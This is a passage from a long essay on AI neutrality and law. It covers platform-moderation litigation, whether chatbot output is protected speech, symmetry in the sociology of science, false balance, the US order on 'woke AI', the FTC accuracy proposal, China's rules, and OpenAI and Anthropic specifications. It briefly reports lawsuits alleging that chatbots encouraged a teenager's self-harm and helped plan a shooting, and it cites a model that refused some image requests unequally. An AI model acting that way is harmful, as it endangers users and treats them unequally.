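The Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the district court later in 2024. In August 2025 the trade associations, NetChoice and CCIA, revised their claims in their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). They still challenge HB 20 as a whole, but also ask the court to protect feeds on eight named services, including Facebook, Reddit, X and YouTube. They quote footnote 5 and deny that it describes any of these services, saying that none uses moderation algorithms that respond solely to users' behaviour.

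The denial is plausible, since all eight services publish rules about what they remove, but it is less convincing for some than for others. The complaint itself quotes Reddit's statement that "Every community on Reddit is defined by its users." Reddit had told the Supreme Court that people, rather than centralised algorithms, mostly chose what it displayed. Alito replied that platforms that leave all the curation to others can hardly claim that the result expresses their own views. Reddit does enforce some site-wide rules, so a court could find that what a reader sees results partly from the company's choices and partly from its users'.

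In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle, who first blocked the state's law in 2021, refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial. According to Masnick and Gellis of the website Techdirt, he again found that the First Amendment protects content moderation and thought parts of the law were "literally impossible" to obey. CCIA says the lawsuits kept both states' requirements to carry posts from taking effect. Neither case has settled how the law should treat a feed that only follows its users.

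### Carriers, hosts and recommenders

Before the Supreme Court heard the cases, legal scholars had argued about whether platforms are common carriers. In "Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?" (2021), Eugene Volokh distinguished hosting a post, which means keeping it available to people who look for it or follow its author, from recommending it to people who did not ask for it. He thought a state could probably require large platforms to host lawful posts whatever their viewpoint, much as a telephone company must carry calls. But he thought the First Amendment probably protects a platform's recommendations, because they involve judgements about what deserves attention.

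This distinction fits Moody fairly well. Kagan suggested that passing on private messages may involve less editorial choice than arranging a feed, which would leave states more room to regulate messaging. The distinction also shows why HB 20 goes so far, since its requirement of equal visibility for opposing views would have applied to rankings as well as deletions.

Adam Candeub and other legal scholars supported the states in Moody. Candeub describes common carriage as a bargain. On that view, platforms owe equal treatment in return for their protection under Section 230. But Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material they consider objectionable. Congress was therefore encouraging them to moderate, which is hard to reconcile with a bargain in which they give up the right to choose what they carry.

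Christopher Yoo, who filed a brief on the other side, had argued in 2021 that the common-carrier label cannot justify the kind of duty Texas wanted to impose. In his account, a company is a carrier if it offers to serve everyone, and a company that keeps editorial discretion over what it carries has not made that offer. A legislature cannot change this just by calling the company a carrier. The weakness of this test is that a company can escape the duty by announcing that it discriminates.

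"Uncommon Carriage" (2024), by Blake Reid, went further, arguing that common carriage law has never been coherent enough to show whether regulating the internet is constitutional or wise. Courts would do better to ask what a particular rule requires and why. The history of the telegraph and broadband supports Reid, because people who agreed on what the duty required still disagreed about whom it covered.

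Volokh's distinction is little help with chatbots, because they write their own answers instead of hosting other people's posts. A state that required chatbots to treat all viewpoints equally would be telling them what to say, so the main question is whether the First Amendment protects what they write.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

In "Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment" (2023), Cass Sunstein argued that an AI system has no right to free speech, but the people who use it to speak do, and so do people who want to read what it produces. Libel is no more protected when software writes it. But a government that banned AI-generated criticism of the president would be discriminating by viewpoint and depriving readers of something they have a right to receive. On this approach, a court does not have to decide whether an AI system's answer expresses the company's values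 or the user's.

A federal judge considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech.

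In a 1983 case about a licence for exhibiting a talking cat called Blackie, an appeals court wrote that the cat was not a person with free-speech rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Garcia's lawyers used the decision to argue that speech needs a person as its speaker, and that the defendants "cannot have it both ways". The company's lawyers called the comparison misplaced.

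In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words put together by a language model were similar in the relevant way. Conway cited Barrett's opinion and thought the chatbot was more like the cases Barrett was unsure about than like an algorithm that carries out a human decision.

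Barrett's opinion only partly supports this. She asked whether a company says something by removing other people's posts, which depends on somebody having chosen to remove them. A reader can understand and learn from a chatbot's reply, whoever or whatever chose the words. Barrett's doubts therefore bear on whether the reply is the company's speech, but not on Sunstein's point about readers. Conway's ruling was also provisional, because she declined to call the output speech but did not decide that it wasn't.

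The ruling let Garcia pursue product-liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas in its replies. That division seems sensible for something like a missing age check. It is harder to apply to Garcia's complaint that the chatbot seemed too human, because the chatbot creates that impression largely through what it says. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. A company that builds a model may therefore be liable for how the model behaves in someone else's app.

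Outside groups joined both sides of the dispute. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that a model's outputs lack human intent and expressive purpose, and compared them to machine-made works that copyright law does not protect. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's analysis unduly narrow and asked for a prompt appeal, because early decisions about a new medium have lasting effects. The parties settled instead. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported the dismissal of the case that January, so the ruling binds no other court.

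### The arguments of 2026

The question has come up again in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University in April 2025 has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a defence that does not depend on free speech. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

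Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy the complaint and lawmakers to use it as a list of things to prohibit. Florida is defending a law that limits what platforms may remove while suing a company over what its chatbot does. The two positions are compatible, but together they would give the state considerable influence over what people read online.

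Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, focuses on that danger. He argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide which outputs to allow. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, replies in effect that the harms are real and that companies should answer for them. The two differ on how much protection would follow from calling the output speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* favours protection and accepts that it would probably defeat most negligence claims, unless a plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

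That is hard on people whom a chatbot has harmed, and Sunstein's argument does not obviously require it. A reader's right to receive a chatbot's answer about the merits of rent control is a good reason to stop Texas or Florida from dictating that answer. It is a much weaker reason to excuse a company that ignored warnings that its product was encouraging children to hurt themselves. Courts could protect the answer about rent control more strongly than the encouragement of self-harm, while accepting that both involve words. They would still have trouble with cases in between, such as a chatbot that gives lawful but reckless medical advice.

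### What a developer gains by claiming no values

Moody gives a developer some reason to say that its model has values. A developer that has published a specification that requires the model to present both sides on abortion can compare that document with Facebook's standards and argue that the model's answers carry out the developer's own editorial decision. A developer whose model only gives users what they seem to want is closer to the feeds in footnote 5.

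But a specification does not make every answer the company's speech. An instruction to present both sides on abortion resembles Barrett's example of people who decide which posts to exclude and have software do it, while an instruction to "be fair" resembles her example of the AI tool that is left to determine what is hateful. The more a developer leaves to the model, the harder it is to trace a particular answer to a human decision.

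A company that claims the answers as its own speech can also lose other defences. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after its algorithm recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, Section 230's protection for other people's information did not cover them. A company that wants this protection has a reason to say it only passes on what others have said, as Google did in the German cases about autocomplete and AI summaries.

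AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* discusses two appeals judges, Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson, who would deny Section 230 protection to algorithms tailored to individual users' preferences. If courts adopted that view and also read footnote 5 narrowly, a company that only followed its users could lose both its Section 230 and First Amendment defences.

Until courts settle these questions, a developer has reasons to describe the same model in different ways. It can resist a state's attempt to dictate the model's opinions by saying that the answers express the company's judgement, and defend itself against a lawsuit over an answer by saying that the model was only responding to its users. Gillespie observed that the word "platform" is convenient for companies in a similar way. The federal order on AI neutrality gives companies that sell to the government another reason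 to claim that their models take no side.

Such claims may be honest. Users may well determine how formal a chatbot's replies are while the company decides what it says about abortion. But a claim to have no values can be worth a lot of money, so outsiders should check it as carefully as a claim to have good ones. They can ask which user behaviour the developer rewards, which conversations it discards and what the model does when users disagree. A model specification should say which defaults come from the company's judgement and which from users' behaviour, and the company should give the same account if someone sues it.

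## The fluoridation dispute: what happens to an observer who treats both sides alike

A developer that does not want its model to take positions can have it present both sides of a question and let the user choose. From the 1970s onwards, sociologists of science tried a more demanding version, studying scientific disputes while treating both sides alike. Some later described how the disputants used the results.

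### Explaining true and false beliefs in the same way

Sociologists used to look for the social causes of a belief mainly when they thought it was wrong. Dozens of them studied fluoridation, the practice of adding fluoride to public water supplies to reduce tooth decay, and almost all took for granted that it was scientifically correct. To explain why people opposed it, they suggested poor education, conservative politics, old age, alienation or confusion. They seldom asked why dentists and health officials supported it, because its effectiveness seemed to explain their support.

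In 1976 the philosopher David Bloor proposed the symmetry principle, which says that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A researcher who applied it to fluoridation would ask about the training, careers and loyalties of its supporters as well as its opponents. Evidence can still be part of the explanation, because Bloor expected social causes to work alongside others. But the researcher may not explain one side's beliefs by evidence alone and the other's by psychology alone.

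Critics took Bloor to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor replied that he had asked for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and that the principle presupposes a difference between them. A doctor can be equally curious about why one patient recovered and another died without thinking the two outcomes equally good.

Many STS researchers treated the principle as a form of neutrality. They set aside the question of who was right and examined everyone with the same tools, which is neutrality of treatment.

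### Three researchers and their disputants

The method is easiest to follow when the dispute is over. In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) describe what happened when each of them tried to be even-handed about an ongoing dispute.

When Brian Martin studied the fluoridation dispute, he knew one prominent critic of fluoridation but did not feel strongly about it, and went on drinking fluoridated water. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries, and supporters and opponents were about equally likely to reply. Some opponents then sent him many articles and suggested other people to contact, which no supporter did. Martin also interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia, and sent them all a draft paper. Five of the opponents commented on it, some critically. Only two supporters answered, one to say he wanted nothing to do with the article and the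 other to ask Martin not to mention him. When the work appeared in journals, opponents circulated copies.

Evelleen Richards studied the claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that very large doses of vitamin C could help control cancer. Pauling and Cameron disputed the negative results of two trials at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. They gave Richards an office at their institute, months of access to their letters and a photocopier. The editor of the New England Journal of Medicine was too busy for an interview, and the National Cancer Institute offered her one hour with a stand-in. Richards's paper examined the case for vitamin C and orthodox cancer research in the same way. Charles Moertel, one of the Mayo Clinic researchers, admired the part on vitamin C but called the part on orthodox research a diatribe.

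Pauling began citing Richards in his lectures, and his institute came to regard Richards as the dispute's "official unbiased historian". Richards eventually objected to a draft government report that left out Pauling's criticisms of the trials, and accepted that in doing so he was taking part in the dispute.

Pam Scott's case concerned a new Australian laboratory that planned to import live foot-and-mouth virus. Farmers feared the virus would escape. The laboratory's supporters had called the farmers irrational and presented their own argument as purely scientific, so they had more to lose than the farmers from an account of the politics on both sides. Farmers' groups invited Scott to speak, while a supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up".

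Scott and colleagues concluded that a symmetrical analysis is "almost always more useful" to the side with less scientific credibility, and that this side is more likely to try to recruit the researcher. One side has most of the authority before the researcher arrives, so giving both the same hearing and the same scrutiny raises the standing of fluoridation's critics and lowers that of its supporters. This can happen without anyone intending it, as in Winner's argument about artefacts.

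Three cases that the researchers picked and reported themselves cannot show that the claim holds "almost always". Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, defends it as a tendency and lists further disputes that fit. He also corrects readers who assumed that the side with less scientific authority also has less power. A tobacco company sued by dying smokers has weak scientific evidence and plenty of money, and an even-handed study would probably help the company. Martin and a co-author had hoped that a symmetrical study of repetition strain injury would help injured workers, who had the stronger scientific case in Australia. They came to think that employers and governments trying to limit payments were more likely to use it.

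One case in the 1990 article fits its claim less well. Two sociologists described their work on laetrile, an unproven cancer treatment, as impartial and symmetrical, yet the American Cancer Society used it against the treatment. Scott and colleagues explain that the sociologists were not really being symmetrical, because they had kept facts apart from values and had taken care not to suggest that both sides were equally legitimate. That may be right, but if researchers treat every account that helps the orthodox side as insufficiently symmetrical, no case can count against the claim.

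### Is the method biased if only one side can use the results?

Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, had had a similar experience. He and Trevor Pinch had studied the dispute over psychic phenomena, and parapsychologists used their work as support. In *Captives and victims*, Collins (1991) agreed with almost all of the 1990 article but rejected what he took to be its conclusion, that trying to be neutral is pointless.

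For Collins, neutrality is a rule about how to do research, and a researcher can follow it while accepting that the results will help some people more than others. Some scientists have left nuclear weapons research because they feared its consequences, but they didn't think those consequences had affected how they did the research. Collins also pointed out that governments often dismiss careful studies of poverty or unemployment as ideological. Sociologists make this easier when they agree that no study can be neutral.

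Some critics had said that Collins and Pinch adopted the parapsychologists' language and point of view. Collins distinguished this accusation, which anyone can check by reading the work, from one based on how other people use the findings, which researchers cannot defend themselves against.

In their rejoinder, *Who's a captive? Who's a victim?*, Martin, Richards and Scott argued that a method is hard to separate from its effects. A researcher who takes the critics of fluoridation seriously loses the cooperation of its supporters, so the evidence becomes lopsided. Funders also favour methods that are likely to produce the answers they want. Collins accepted that symmetrical analysis usually helps the side with less scientific credibility, and all three thought that nobody who knew this could choose the method neutrally.

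The argument about choice proves less than they claimed. If a judge lets a despised defendant speak for as long as a respected accuser, this helps the defendant, and the judge knows it, but the hearing is still fair. It is neutral in how it treats the two sides, though not in its effect on them. The judge owes the accuser a good reason for the rule, and there is one, since anybody might be accused some day.

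The argument about access is stronger because it concerns how the two sides were treated. Richards could read hundreds of Pauling's and Cameron's letters but had only one guarded hour with the cancer institute, so the two sides could not receive the same scrutiny, however fairly Richards wrote. As Richards noted, the letters also exposed the motives of vitamin C's advocates while their opponents' motives stayed private, so the imbalance did not simply favour vitamin C.

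### Objectivity without a view from nowhere

Two feminist scholars rejected both the idea that an observer can stand outside a dispute and the idea that every account of it is as good as any other.

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". Every observer, even a satellite camera, sees from a particular position with particular equipment. She thought relativism was the same trick in another form, "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", because people who treat all views as equal avoid saying where they stand, so nobody can hold them responsible for what they leave out. She wanted situated knowledge instead, meaning accounts from an acknowledged position, which people elsewhere can question and add to. She still thought that some accounts are better than others, and warned against romanticising the views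 of people with little power.

A chatbot's balanced answer can be a small case of what Donna Haraway called the "god trick", which is presenting a view as if it came from nowhere. The user reads two positions without learning who chose them or why there are two rather than five.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* raises a common objection to the postmodernist approach it associates with Haraway, which is that perspectives keep dividing. If no single view represents women, no single view represents black women or working-class women either, and it is hard to analyse anything that affects all women or to act on it together. Haraway answers that people can partly learn to see from one another's positions. That helps in a conversation, but anyone writing a three-paragraph answer must still leave most positions out.

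Harding (1993) argued in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that ordinary scientific method fails to expose assumptions that every laboratory shares. When laboratories with different values repeat an experiment, their results may differ and reveal those values, but a shared assumption affects all the laboratories alike and goes unnoticed. Harding therefore considered the usual standard of objectivity too weak and proposed "strong objectivity", under which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine their subject, and begin with questions that arise in the lives of people at the bottom of society.

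One of Harding's examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Men whose wives cooked, cleaned and looked after the children could see this work as part of nature, so they had no reason to ask why mostly women did it. Starting from the women's lives raises that question but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Harding firmly rejected the idea that sexist theories and their denials are equally true, and compared them to the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round.

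The philosopher Helen Longino objected that this argument undermines itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* calls the problem the bias paradox. If every judgement comes from some social position, there is no neutral position from which to judge that marginalised people have the better view. One reply is that people can rely on standards that aren't neutral until somebody gives a reason to doubt them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory now tend to claim only that some people have an advantage on particular problems. That claim is plausible and often testable. A hospital cleaner, for example, may well know better than the manager which floors are slippery.

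Harding's argument is about people with a low position in society. Opponents of fluoridation might say it favours them, but holding a belief that most scientists reject doesn't by itself put someone in that position, as the tobacco company shows. Harding's point about shared assumptions is more useful to a developer. If everyone who reviews a model's answers takes the same thing for granted, their ratings will agree and so appear accurate.

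### What balance does to readers

Journalists have long followed the rule of presenting both sides. This can lead to false balance, which means giving two views equal space although the evidence strongly favours one. Climate change is the usual example. About 97% of scientific reports on the question support the conclusion that humans are warming the planet, yet many news reports have given one scientist and one doubter equal space.

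Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested the effect in three experiments, published in 2022 as *When fairness is flawed*. Participants saw contrarian claims (for example, that climate change is not a problem) either alone or paired with the view of climate scientists. The claims lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when the scientists' view appeared beside them. It made no difference whether the contrarian was an expert.

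Some participants then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, which stressed that experts broadly agree. Their estimates of the consensus did not fall, and some measures of belief and perceived agreement rose. Northwestern University (2022) says editors can use such statements when they report both sides.

Stating the consensus may not always work. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes other experiments in which quoting both sides made readers think there was a controversy even after they had been told about the consensus. Imundo and Rapp's participants read the consensus statement after the contrarian claims, which may have helped, but the two sets of experiments probably differed in other ways too.

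These experiments support the explanation that Scott and colleagues gave for their own experience, and they are better evidence for it because the experimenters controlled what people read. Giving both sides equal space moves readers towards the view with less expert support, so its effect on them is not neutral.

### Deciding which questions are open

A chatbot that answered every question with "some say, others say" would therefore mislead people about settled questions, even if users on both sides approved of its balance. Bloor's principle does not justify such answers, because it is about explaining why people hold their beliefs, whereas someone with cancer who asks about vitamin C wants to know whether it works.

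So someone at the company has to decide which questions are open, and often only part of a question is. Whether fluoride reduces tooth decay and what dose does harm are empirical questions, and the evidence may be stronger on one than on the other. Whether a town may treat everyone's water without asking each resident is a question about consent, and people who agree about fluoride's effect on teeth can still disagree about that. The model can present both sides of the consent question without implying that every claim about fluoride and health has equal support.

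People who dispute a settled matter will press the developer to treat it as open, often with more effort than anyone else, as Martin's correspondents did. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether vitamin C cures cancer, and it replies that clinical trials have not shown this. Thirty of them believe in the cure, and 20 of those click thumbs down. Of the other 970, ten click thumbs up. Two-thirds of the ratings are then negative, although only 3% of users disagreed. If the developer treats the ratings as a sign of controversy and trains the model to hedge, believers can quote the hedged answer as support, much as Pauling quoted Richards. A company with money at stake could organise the same pressure on a larger scale.

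Experts are sometimes wrong, so a developer also needs a way to reopen settled questions. It can publish who decides that a matter is settled, what evidence they relied on and what would change their minds. Many complaints could then prompt a review without affecting its result. Under such a rule, a thumbs-down button would have done little for Pauling, but he could have submitted his criticisms of the Mayo Clinic trials, and someone would have had to answer them.

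## The US government's rule that AI be neutral, and the defaults companies have written

A developer could follow a government's definition of neutrality instead of deciding for itself which questions are open. Voters who disliked the definition could remove the officials behind it, which they cannot do to a company's staff. Since July 2025, the United States has had an official definition for the language models that federal agencies buy.

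### The order and its examples

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

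The order describes three unnamed models that went wrong. One changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures, which matches what Google's Gemini did in early 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. The third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

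The first example is a factual error. The second is unequal treatment, which anyone can detect by changing one word of the request. The third is a moral judgement that most people would find absurd, but nobody can look up the right answer. Rules about accuracy and equal treatment would cover the first two without mentioning DEI.

The order binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the company must pay for the model's removal. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. But at the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

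### What agencies ask companies for

In December 2025, Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, sent agencies detailed instructions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) applies the two principles to every language model an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. National security systems and models under free open-source licences are exempt. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

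A company must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and what tests found, guidance for users, and a way to send complaints. An agency that wants more can ask about the system prompt, the filters, and any changes the company made to satisfy another government. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that pair matching political questions. The agency should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

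Hickok (2026) objects that companies are allowed to evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The first objection matters more, because a company that writes its own test can choose questions its model handles well. Outsiders could find flaws in the test if they could read it, but under the memo companies send their documents to the agency, and no one has to publish them.

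The memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Soon afterwards, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, drafted contract terms that again named DEI as an ideological dogma that AI systems may not favour. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), this March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June draft dropped that qualification, so contractors would have to ensure that the system complies. This would be demanding for a firm that resells a model it did not build.

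### Can a rule name one ideology and be neutral?

The relabelling test from voting theory also applies here. Suppose a later president replaced "DEI" in the order with "Christian nationalism" and changed nothing else. Many people who support the present order would object, with good reason, because the new version would single out their side's ideas for suspicion. The order fails the test because it names DEI. The memo's wording passes, although officials would still decide in each case what counts as a dogma.

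The order's definition of DEI could also discourage companies from following its truth-seeking principle. The definition includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which people of almost any outlook could condemn. But it also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some claims about unconscious bias are empirical claims that psychologists test and dispute. If a government lawyer asks whether a pattern of hiring suggests discrimination, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report the evidence, whichever conclusion it supports. A company worried about its contract may prefer a model that avoids the subject.

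So the order lacks neutrality of justification, since defending its choice of example means assuming that one side of a current dispute is wrong. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts it with the AI order in which President Biden warned that irresponsibly deployed systems had reproduced existing inequities. Each president began with the error he considered worse, which for Biden was models that repeat society's prejudices and for Trump was models whose developers have overcorrected for them.

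Much of the order is easier to defend. A government may insist on accuracy in what it buys, and a taxpayer who asks an agency's chatbot about a pension cannot take the question to a competitor. The order also allows companies to be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and directs officials to avoid excessive detail. A buyer of any political outlook could want accuracy and disclosure, and deleting "such as DEI" from the order would not affect either.

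The rule bans only judgements that developers encode "intentionally", so it can restrict the correction of a slant more than the slant itself. If a chatbot picks up a slant against rent control from its users' conversations, the ban does not apply, because nobody put the slant there intentionally. But a developer that notices the slant and trains it away is acting intentionally, and might have to show that its correction is not ideological.

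### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed on 1 July 2026 to apply a similar idea to products sold to the public. FTC (2026) said companies could be breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, if they distort a system's answers to achieve undisclosed "ideological objectives".

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument that a company misleads customers if it deliberately trains its AI system to pursue an undisclosed aim other than giving accurate and objective answers. The reasoning is that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give such answers, and customers reasonably believe them. Mistakes that come from the technology's limits generally do not count as misleading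 customers. A company can protect itself by disclosing the aim prominently enough to change what customers expect, which a line in the terms of service would not do.

The proposal is also aimed at Colorado's revised AI act, passed in May 2026, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company might steer its system's output to comply with such a law, and that this could deceive consumers even though a state required it. Federal law would then override Colorado's where the two conflict. As a result, training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups may be illegal, according to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026).

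Whether that makes sense depends on what "accurate" means. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, trained on an employer's past promotions. The employer rarely promoted graduates of women's colleges, so the tool marks them down, and the company removes the penalty. If the tool is meant to predict whom this employer would have promoted, the change makes it less accurate. If it is meant to find people who would do the job well, the change may make it more accurate. Someone has to decide what the tool is for before anyone can judge whether the company distorted its output or only altered it.

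ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) also objects that the FTC misunderstands both how developers build these systems and what accuracy means. Every stage of training steers a language model, so it has no original, unsteered state for a developer to corrupt. The NCLC, a consumer law centre that represents people on low incomes, disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Its *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* cites more than a decade of research on evaluating AI systems. The applicant-ranking example suggests that neither side can be right about every case.

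Other critics doubt that the government should be judging answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. TechFreedom (2026) notes that when the FTC banned certain impersonations in 2024, it left out false statements that were not material to a commercial transaction, such as political ones. Techdirt (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, recalls that Congress curbed the agency's powers after it tried to limit advertising of sugary food to children in 1978.

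The core of the theory is sound. If a company advertised an objective chatbot and secretly trained it to favour one candidate, it would be deceiving its customers whoever the candidate was, and an investigator could establish this by comparing the advertisements with the training instructions. But the FTC's examples are politically one-sided. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* quotes the FTC's speculation that a developer might distort facts to correct "historical injustices". Yet the FTC also objects to changing answers under political pressure. Read literally, that would cover a company that quietly moved its chatbot to the right to please the White House.

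The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would not create a new offence, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes. Public comments closed on 31 July, and a month later the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal.

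### China's official values

China's government requires companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", and does not claim to be neutral between political views. Under its interim measures, in force since August 2023, these companies' systems may not produce material that incites people to subvert state power. The same article of the measures forbids discrimination by ethnicity, belief or sex, so some of what the American order calls DEI is a legal duty in China.

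A technical standard from 2024 set numerical requirements for these duties. Each company keeps a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second. The second list has to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply by having its model decline every sensitive question.

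The American order is much narrower than China's rules. A company that dislikes the order can give up federal contracts and sell everyone else a model that promotes DEI. The FTC's proposal would still allow this if the company clearly told its customers. In China, a company that rejects the official values cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. But both governments have named some of the ideas that a model should promote or avoid, and people who hold the disfavoured ideas have no reason to regard the result as neutral.

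### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Governments leave most contested questions to the companies. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave mainly in its Model Spec, which it revises every few months. The December 2025 version makes an objective point of view the default. On a disputed subject, the model should describe the significant positions fairly and make clear how much support each has, so that balance does not mislead. It should generally not take a stance on moral questions, but should say plainly that clear violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. It should also have no agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics as ways of pursuing one.

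Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It may decline to share a view while admitting that it has one. When asked to argue for a position, it should make a case that people who hold it would recognise as their own. Anthropic adds that none of this excuses false balance where the evidence is clear.

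Both chatbots should therefore answer a question about abortion in much the same way. The documents differ more in how they describe the model. OpenAI wants a model that doesn't try to steer the user in any direction, while Anthropic allows for one that has opinions and keeps them to itself, as a mediator presumably does.

Both companies let people change the default. A ChatGPT user can ask for a one-sided essay. A business that builds a debating app on Claude can turn off Claude's default of giving balanced answers, and Anthropic gives such businesses more freedom than it gives individual users. Neither users nor businesses can change certain other rules. OpenAI does not let anyone use its models for political manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. One of Anthropic's few absolute prohibitions is on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power,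 and no business may turn Claude against the basic interests of the people using it.

The fixed rules aren't neutral in effect, since OpenAI's ban hurts a campaign that relies on targeted messages more than one that relies on rallies. They come closer to neutrality of justification, because voters in every party have reason not to want a machine exploiting their particular weaknesses. The defaults are harder to defend in this way because neither company has a formula for which questions are contested. Both have treated abortion as an open question and slavery as a settled one, which nearly everyone will accept, but readers have to trust each company's judgement on the cases in between.

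### How the two companies test themselves

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500 on 100 topics, each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair requesting the same task from opposite political sides |
| What it measures | Dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, and refusals | Whether both requests get equally good help; also mentions of opposing views, and refusals |
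| Who grades | OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones | Even-handed in 95% of pairs (Claude Opus 4.1) and 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

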